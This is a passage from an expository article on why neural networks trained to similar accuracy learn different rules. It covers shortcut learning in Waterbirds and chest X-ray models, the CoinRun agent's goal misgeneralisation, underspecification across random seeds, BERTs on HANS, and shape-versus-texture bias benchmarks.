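They scored the result by *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst.

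| Last layer | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 per cent | 98.1 per cent |
| Refitted | 92.9 per cent | 94.2 per cent |

Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4 per cent on that group.

The average weights each group by its share of the training images, so it approximates accuracy on an ordinary held-out test. The original layer scores higher on this average because the background usually helps. An engineer who chose between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would have kept the original layer, which relies on the background as a shortcut.

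For an image x, the two classifiers compute

f_old(x) = g_old(φ(x))

f_new(x) = g_new(φ(x))

When the first classifier gets a waterbird on land wrong and the second gets it right, the activity φ(x) is identical in both, so the mistake cannot be due to missing information. The original layer weighted that information wrongly. So one φ can support different classification rules in a network that learned its own features, as it did in the world of four pictures.

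However, the new layer learned the intended rule only because people trained it on images in which the background no longer predicted the answer. To choose those images, they had to know that the background was the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that doesn't need balanced groups. It holds back some training examples and gives more weight to those with a high error, so it still depends on the data containing exceptions that people have labelled correctly.

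The network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many kinds of bird, so its representation may have contained useful bird features before it saw Waterbirds. When the researchers trained such a network with no exceptions, it scored 38.4 per cent on the worst group. When tested on the same birds against plain grey, it scored 94 per cent, almost as high as a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

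To see whether this depended on pretraining, they also trained networks from scratch on images like those Shah and colleagues had used, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. When the digit always predicted the label, these networks also relied on the digit alone. A refitted layer could still classify by the lower picture when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label only 99 per cent of the time, a refitted layer could classify even the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone. Networks therefore seem to lose the harder feature completely only when the shortcut is perfect and much easier than that feature.

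Izmailov and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to several other problems and found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from specialised methods. On realistic medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that refitting the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy, but the new classifier was still susceptible to shortcuts. A last layer fitted to a small sample has its own inductive bias, and a shortcut that nobody has balanced in that sample may still be the easiest feature for it to use.

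### Race in chest X-rays

In Waterbirds, a successful refit is good news because it shows that the network represents the feature people want it to use. In medicine, researchers have used the same operation to look for a feature they don't want a network to use.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On X-rays the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65,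 so the networks were not relying only on one of these. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out the anatomy.

The researchers trained these networks to predict race, but a network trained to detect disease might ignore the same information. An early version of the study argued that disease networks probably do use race, because a new last layer fitted to a frozen disease network could predict race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) repeated this test with four frozen networks.

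| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for White patients | AUC for Asian patients | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had not been trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned race as a shortcut for disease, yet it passed the test as well as the disease networks did. Passing is therefore almost no evidence of how much weight the disease classifier gives race, although failing would have ruled out reliance on it.

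Glocker and colleagues therefore tried other tests. They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together, and it detected disease no better than the disease-only network. Its race predictions had an average AUC about 0.17 higher than those of a new layer trained on the disease-only network's features, so the disease-only network represented race much less strongly than it could have. They also examined the main directions in which each network's internal activity varied. In the joint network, the direction that best separated diseases was largely distinct from those that separated races. In the disease-only network, they saw no obvious pattern by race, although statistical tests found some small associations.

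Unequal errors could also be a sign that a network uses race. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that X-ray classifiers were more likely to miss disease in under-served groups of patients. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets so that the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease. In one of their two X-ray collections, the networks then seemed to wrongly call scans healthy at similar rates across the groups. But the networks were still worse at detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

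Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, concluded instead that disease networks do use demographic shortcuts, though they accept that a network need not use everything it represents. They compared disease networks trained with different settings. The better a new last layer could predict race from a network, the more the network's rate of missed effusions differed between Black and White patients, with a correlation of 0.71. This fits their conclusion, but a setting that makes a network represent race more strongly may also change its errors in some other way. Training methods designed to remove demographic information or balance the groups reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not hold on data from other hospitals.

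Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this most directly, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They fitted linear classifiers for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, to frozen representations from six general-purpose networks. Then they removed the part of the representation that was linearly predictable from one patient attribute, refitted the classifiers, and measured how far the AUC fell.

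| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of these three attributes to decode, but the classifiers depended on it most. Across all 24 attributes, the strength of an attribute's association with a finding among these patients explained about half of the variation in how much the classifiers depended on it. How well the attribute could be decoded predicted this much less well. The classifiers' AUC also differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times the AUC lost by removing race.

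This is good evidence that such classifiers can do without the linear part of the race information, but weaker evidence that the original classifiers ignored it. The researchers refitted each classifier after the removal, so it could have compensated by using other features correlated with race. The removal was also incomplete, since a small nonlinear network could still predict race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. With a nonlinear removal method, race and sex again ranked last among five attributes, which makes large hidden reliance on race less likely. Heavy direct reliance on race now looks unlikely in these classifiers, which were frozen general-purpose networks with a linear layer on top. It remains an open question in the networks that Yang and colleagues studied, because all the weights in those networks were trained to detect disease.

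Race is also easier to decode from some kinds of images than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at a second institution. Their race predictions were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

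### The coin at the end of the level

The program that kept running to the right when researchers moved the coin is harder to diagnose. In the game, CoinRun, a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded their agent (the program that chooses the character's moves) only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always beside the end wall. When they moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles competently.

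The agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest values just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the same training had produced a critic that valued being near the wall and an actor that moved right, and neither relied on the coin.

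None of this shows whether the agent represented the coin. It might have failed to distinguish a coin in mid-level from the scenery, or it might have distinguished the coin but given it no weight in choosing a move. The agent's visible behavior would be the same in either case. The critic's output was insensitive to the coin, but that doesn't show whether its internal activity was too, and it is even weaker evidence about the actor.

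How often the agent got the coin is only slightly more informative. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected 59.13 per cent of the moved coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This could mean that the coin had a weak influence on the actor's moves. *CoinRun* suggests a simpler explanation, that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and therefore covered more ground.

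Agents of this kind can learn about the coin, since moving it in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each level could reach coins anywhere. But these agents had trained with varied coin positions, so their success doesn't show what the original agent represented.

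Langosco and colleagues did not probe the actor for the coin's position. A probe might well find it, since even random weights preserved some information about race in the X-rays, and a coin is much easier to see. It would be more informative to refit the actor's last layer on levels where the coin has been moved, with the earlier layers frozen. If the agent then went for the coin, its representation must already have carried enough information to find it, and the original last layer gave that information too little weight. If the agent still ran past the coin, the information might be missing, or present in a form that a single layer could not use.

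## Why do equally accurate models draw different boundaries?

The two last layers that Kirichenko and colleagues fitted to their bird network scored differently on an ordinary held-out test, and the one that relied on the background scored higher. But classifiers often have practically equal scores, and then the test gives engineers no reason to choose one over another. Engineers who train a model only once may not even know that there was a choice.

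### One procedure, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in systems for vision, language and medicine. They call everything that turns training data into a trained model a *pipeline*. Let R(f) be the risk of a rule f on inputs from the training source, and let ε be a small tolerance. The near-best rules are

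F* = {f that the pipeline could return, with R(f) ≤ lowest risk + ε}

A pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many rules. This does no harm if the rules also behave alike on other inputs. If they don't, the pipeline may fail to return a rule that people would accept, even when F* contains one, because it selects rules only by their risk.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar kind of failure, which the training data force on a model. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the pictures, so the most accurate classifier for these photographs has to use the ink. Every well-trained network should fail in the same way once the ink is gone. If identical training runs fail in different ways, the data did not force the failure.

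D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by retraining each pipeline several times, usually changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They checked that the models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran three kinds of *stress test*. A stratified test separately scores groups within the ordinary test set, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs. A contrastive test alters an input, for example by replacing "a man" with "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. A few dozen seeds can sample only a small part of F*, so this method probably underestimates the variation.

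### Two epidemics with the same first weeks

Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. Each infected person stays infectious for D days on average, and β is the transmission rate. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·I·S/N − I/D

Early on, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day:

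| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | β − 1/D | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 per cent |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 48 per cent |

Both pairs of values fit the early counts, but one gives a forecast peak more than a hundred times as high. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. The model's form was exactly right, since they had used it to generate the data. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how the virus behaves in patients.

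### Corrupted photographs and kidney injury

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. They tested both sets of copies on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

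| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. All of them did badly on the pixelated pictures, but how badly depended on the seed, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict which copies would do best. Changes in brightness had a much smaller effect, so training seems to have settled some aspects of the rule better than others.

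In the medical case with the clearest shortcut, a system estimates the risk that a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine levels in the blood. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in a routine morning set of tests, but doctors order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer monitoring. A network could therefore use the time of a creatinine test, or the other tests done with it, as a shortcut.

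D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks using records from 703,782 patients, with five random seeds for each of three designs. The networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main accuracy measure, where 100 would be perfect. The researchers then shifted each patient's records by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and varied more. These changes altered one network's risk estimates much more than those of another network that differed only in its seed. Most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other.

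A network trained without the timestamps was just as accurate on the ordinary test, so accuracy probably did not require them. A good model could still make some use of the time of day, because kidney function varies somewhat over the day.

### A hundred BERTs

BERT's error about lawyers following judges also depends partly on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out pairs from the same source.

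McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that includes sentence pairs for which simple rules such as word overlap give the wrong answer. Where shared words were a good guide, every model scored at least 93 per cent. Where they were misleading, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, with large differences between constructions:

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
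|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

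Guessing would score 50 per cent, so even the best models had not mastered the grammar. Some models nearly always followed word overlap, while others followed it less than half the time on some constructions.

All 100 models had the same architecture, the same training data and almost the same accuracy, yet they computed different rules. So those three facts together are not enough to identify a model's rule. They do narrow the possibilities, since every model failed on the passive sentences in the last row. The results are also consistent with the guarantees of learning theory, which cover only new sentences from the same source as the training data.

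D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI again fell in a narrow range, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. They also fine-tuned these BERTs to rate how similar two sentences are, then compared how similar each model rated a sentence about a doctor to one about a man and to one about a woman. They did the same for other jobs. The models were about equally accurate on the ordinary task, but the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results.

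### The luck of pretraining

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models to study what the pretraining seed changes. The models trained on geometry problems about 5,175 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to infer the cities' locations from the problems.

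Every model was then fine-tuned on a new problem about four cities: finding the angle between the line joining two of them and the line joining the other two. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test problems combined cities from both groups. The models' pretraining errors fell within a 5 per cent band, but their accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Most did poorly, and only 15 reached 30 per cent. The tenth of models with the lowest pretraining error included two of those 15, about as many as a random tenth would. Accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind was also a poor predictor, because the median model scored 89 per cent and many that failed on mixed problems did just as well.

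The differences seem to come from φ, the models' representations. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal activity of a good one, and kept them copying it during fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed problems rose to 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 per cent, even though their outputs became more like the good model's. In a separate version of the experiment, giving models the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy from 17 to 90 per cent, while shuffled coordinates had no effect. This is strong evidence that a better representation can cause better generalisation, although Yang and Park could not say which property makes a representation better.

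Another test used Pythia, a family of public language models, with ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to combine pairs of facts they had only seen separately. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent for models with 160 million parameters, and from 30 to 54 per cent for those with 410 million. Making the weakest small model copy a strong model's deep-layer activity raised its accuracy from 22.2 to 40.3 per cent. A control that only kept the weak model's representation from drifting reached 25.6 per cent.

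### Changing rules during one run

Different *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, can also generalise differently within a single pretraining run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints from the public OLMo3 and Apertus models. One test gave the model 32 addition and subtraction problems whose answers ran in order from 1 to 32, followed by 68 − 62. A model doing arithmetic should answer 6, and a model continuing the count should answer 33. The first 32 problems fit both rules, and the last is a conflict case.

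The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 did not settle on one rule:

| Training text so far (trillions of tokens, or pieces of words) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 | 81 per cent |
| 2.19 | 0 per cent |
| 2.21 | 81.7 per cent |

Other tests showed similar swings. In one, the examples in the prompt had flipped labels, with positive reviews called "negative". Some checkpoints followed the examples and others kept to the usual meaning. In another, the prompt contained dozens of facts about an unnamed historical figure, and the questions required the model to work out who it was and then recall something else. Accuracy varied between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints.

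Wen and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ten common datasets stayed steady, so the model was not getting worse at everything. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers, so they were not caused by counting only fully correct answers. One further training step hardly changed the probabilities, even with a large step size, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. They suspect that circuits for general rules and for shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that the latest training data affect which ones dominate. This is still a conjecture, although they could steer the results of the counting test by choosing which data to train on next.

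The choice of checkpoint also mattered after further training. The researchers picked one checkpoint that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly, then gave both the same training in mathematics. The two scored 36.3 and 29.8 per cent, respectively, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A typical pair would probably differ less, because the researchers picked these two for their contrast.

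### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Two copies of a classifier can disagree about a borderline case without having learned different concepts. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. But when Jordan split the test pictures in half, the top quarter of networks on the first half did only 0.02 per cent better than average on the second. The networks' errors were also almost independent, so knowing that a network had misclassified one picture did little to help predict its mistakes on others.

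This probably explains most of the disagreement on ordinary test data. McCoy and colleagues found that two of their 100 BERTs agreed on the label for 93.1 per cent of the MNLI sentence pairs on average. The models split exactly in half on eight sentence pairs, which plausibly lie near a boundary that the models roughly share. Some stress tests have the same problem. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained skin-condition classifiers, sampling noise could account for the variation within most skin types, although one type seemed to show a real difference.

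The models' accuracies on HANS vary too much for noise to explain. If each model's errors were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on n sentences would be at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 sentences and less for a longer test. The measured standard deviation was 17 points on sentences that swapped subject and object. Jordan also found real differences between seeds when the test data came from another distribution, and when fine-tuning the larger BERT was unstable.

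The models that behave differently also differ in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found separate basins for the BERTs that handled the misleading sentences relatively well and those that failed on them. A basin is a region of weight settings with low error, and a straight line from one basin to another passes through settings with higher error.

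### Accuracy on the line

A second objection is that held-out accuracy is often a very good guide to accuracy elsewhere. The main evidence is *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which Belrose and Pope cited against counting arguments. It compared thousands of models on pairs of test sets, one from the training source and one from another. After the accuracies were rescaled, the models often lay almost on a straight line. A line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, and for 98.4 per cent when models were tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not away from it.

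Models that classified breast tissue slides with 95 per cent accuracy at the hospitals that supplied their training data scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on slides from a new hospital.

Miller and colleagues proved that classifiers' accuracies on two sources should fall along a line in a simple case where the inputs form two bell-shaped clouds and the shift between sources has a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular classifier's weights, so the shift affects all the classifiers in nearly the same way. A stress test for a shortcut is not a random shift, because someone fills it with conflict cases. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with random features and found that a small shift chosen to harm one copy could triple its error while hardly affecting another, equally accurate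 copy.

Rare conflict cases also add little to the error on a new test set, just as they add little to a rule's risk. If they make up 2 per cent of the set, a model that gets them all wrong loses only two percentage points of accuracy, so a plot of models with widely varying accuracies could still look like a line.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of inputs on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did not have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They found groups that made sense to people. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they separated these from examples that were simply hard to classify. A large search might turn up some such groups by chance, so it is important that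 the groups they found were coherent.

Models that are more accurate on data from their training source can be less accurate on data from elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases of this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and argued that earlier studies could miss it by comparing a biased selection of models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the same pattern with coloured digits and satellite images by combining a shortcut with wrong labels in the training data. For the satellite images, stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels restored the usual positive relationship between the two accuracies.

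Engineers can sometimes check, without labelling new data, whether models' accuracies on held-out and new data follow a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when they do, the rates at which pairs of models agree also follow a line, and when they don't, the agreement rates don't either. But *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting accuracy on new data fail when the data divide into groups with strong shortcuts. Held-out accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between models that differ a lot in quality, but it is a poor way to find out which of several equally accurate models relies on a shortcut.

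### Do larger models agree more?

Larger models with more pretraining might move closer to one shared rule, but scale did not reduce every kind of variation. On the kinds of object that ImageNet and ObjectNet have in common, two ResNets disagreed about 24.5 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet ones. Two BiT networks, which are larger and had more pretraining, disagreed about only 9.4 and 25.3 per cent. Some of this lower disagreement comes from higher accuracy, because models that are both right must agree. On pictures with altered contrast, the BiT networks varied more than the ResNets.

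The results for language models are similar. Wen and colleagues found that larger models followed the general rule more often, and that their successes on different datasets were more closely related. Small models were steadier on some tests only because they always followed the shallow pattern. But the large models still switched rules on harder tasks. The range between seeds was wider for the larger Pythia models, though ten runs are too few to establish a trend.

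The largest language models in these seed comparisons had 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and pretraining a leading model many times would be very expensive. Yang and Park acknowledge that nobody knows whether their results hold for models that large. Even if large models agree, they could all have learned the same shortcut, as the 100 BERTs did when each got at least 96 per cent of its answers about passive sentences wrong.

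## Do image classifiers go by shape or by texture?

Models that fail in the same way may share a rule, but their agreement doesn't show what the rule is. Researchers have looked especially hard for the rule in networks trained on ImageNet photographs. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, and a network could use either to label it correctly. Since 2018, several teams have measured how much networks rely on shape and on texture, and have reached opposite conclusions about much the same networks.

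### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of a different one, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) They used *style transfer*, which repaints one picture in the style of another, and started only from pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

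People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Each person saw an image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons, after the researchers had explained that there was no right or wrong answer. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture.

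One likely reason for the networks' low scores is that a network can label most of ImageNet without using shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, which add up evidence from small image patches and cannot use the patches' arrangement. A BagNet with patches only 9 pixels wide had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

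The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these stylised images the same kind of BagNet reached only 10 per cent, while a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79 per cent. This training also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict images from 22 to 81 per cent and made it more accurate under most distortions, such as noise and altered contrast, though not under blur. So a ResNet-50 can learn to classify by shape, but it doesn't need to do so to classify ordinary photographs.

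### What ordinary training does to shape

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of texture bias in how networks are trained. Networks trained directly on images whose shape and texture conflicted learned to classify them by shape at least as easily as by texture. But engineers usually train ImageNet networks on random crops, which can be as small as 8 per cent of the picture. A crop that small from a photo of a cat may show fur but none of the cat's outline. Training on centre crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

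Larger crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2 per cent, without any stylised images. The cost was a fall in ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. The answers behind the two shape-bias scores were as follows:

| ResNet-50 | Matched shape | Matched texture | Matched neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
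| With all the changes | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |

Both networks gave an answer that fitted neither cue for almost two images in five, and the shape bias ignores all of these.

Hermann and colleagues also froze some texture-biased networks and trained linear probes on their internal activity. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, a probe identified the shape of a conflict image 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. In a ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. The AlexNet classified by texture more often than by shape, even though shape was easier to decode from that layer. Shape became less decodable in later layers, so the last part of the network was discarding some of the shape information present earlier. The bird classifier whose last layer Kirichenko and colleagues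 refitted had a similar problem, since its representation could support more accurate answers than it gave.

### Trouble with the pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of the conflict images and how people and networks responded to them:

- The transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects this is hard to avoid, because Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies of the object side by side. Their "bottle texture" was a picture full of bottles.
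- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from across the picture therefore gets more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

In their own experiment, people chose from written names. But that experiment removed cues instead of setting them against each other, so it doesn't measure how much difference the icons made.

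Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a more basic fault: many of the cues are unrecognisable. In one image, a bear's shape disappears under the texture of a clock. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. For the old images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. This casts some doubt on the human score of 95.9 per cent, because people can hardly classify an image by a texture they don't recognise. Part of their apparent preference for shape may come from poor textures.

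They also objected to the formula, because a model that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same shape bias, 80 per cent, as a model that recognises 80 per cent of the shapes and 20 per cent of the textures. The score can even rise while a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with less and less numerical precision, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the old images went up.

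Their last objection was to the short list of allowed answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the old test allows only a few. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image, and "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test counts the answer as "cat". With all the labels allowed, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 4 per cent of the old images and the texture in 21 per cent. With the short list, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent. For the same networks and images, the shape bias calculated from these averages is 16 per cent with all the labels and 40 per cent with the short list.

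Their replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten of the categories are easiest to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as brain coral. People agreed much better about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. To score a network, one finds the rank r of the correct label among all its guesses for each of N images, and computes

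sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r

Each correct label adds 1 divided by its rank, so first place adds 1 and second place adds a half. Shape and texture get separate sensitivity scores, so a network can do well or badly on both. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Both scores fell, as expected, for the ResNets with reduced precision.

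REFINED-BIAS has better images and a more informative score than the earlier test, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing. It shows each cue in a pure form instead of forcing a choice between two. The balance it reports between shape and texture also depends on which ten categories of each the researchers picked. They judged the benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected from various training methods, which is weaker support than an independent check.

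*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ratio in another way. It tests networks on generated sets of 16 square patches that form a picture of one object in one arrangement and of a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it recognises both objects. Because the two pictures contain identical patches, texture alone isn't enough to recognise both, and ignoring texture doesn't help.

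Training on stylised images had greatly raised the shape bias, but it hardly improved this score. The retraining by Geirhos and colleagues may therefore have weakened their network's use of texture more than it improved its recognition of whole shapes. Weaker use of texture would still change which cue determines the label when shape and texture conflict.

### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy a network keeps. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. To remove global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To remove local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid. To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test.

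| Share of accuracy kept | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

(A vision transformer compares patches from anywhere in the picture instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. The CLIP model here is a vision transformer trained on pictures together with their captions.)

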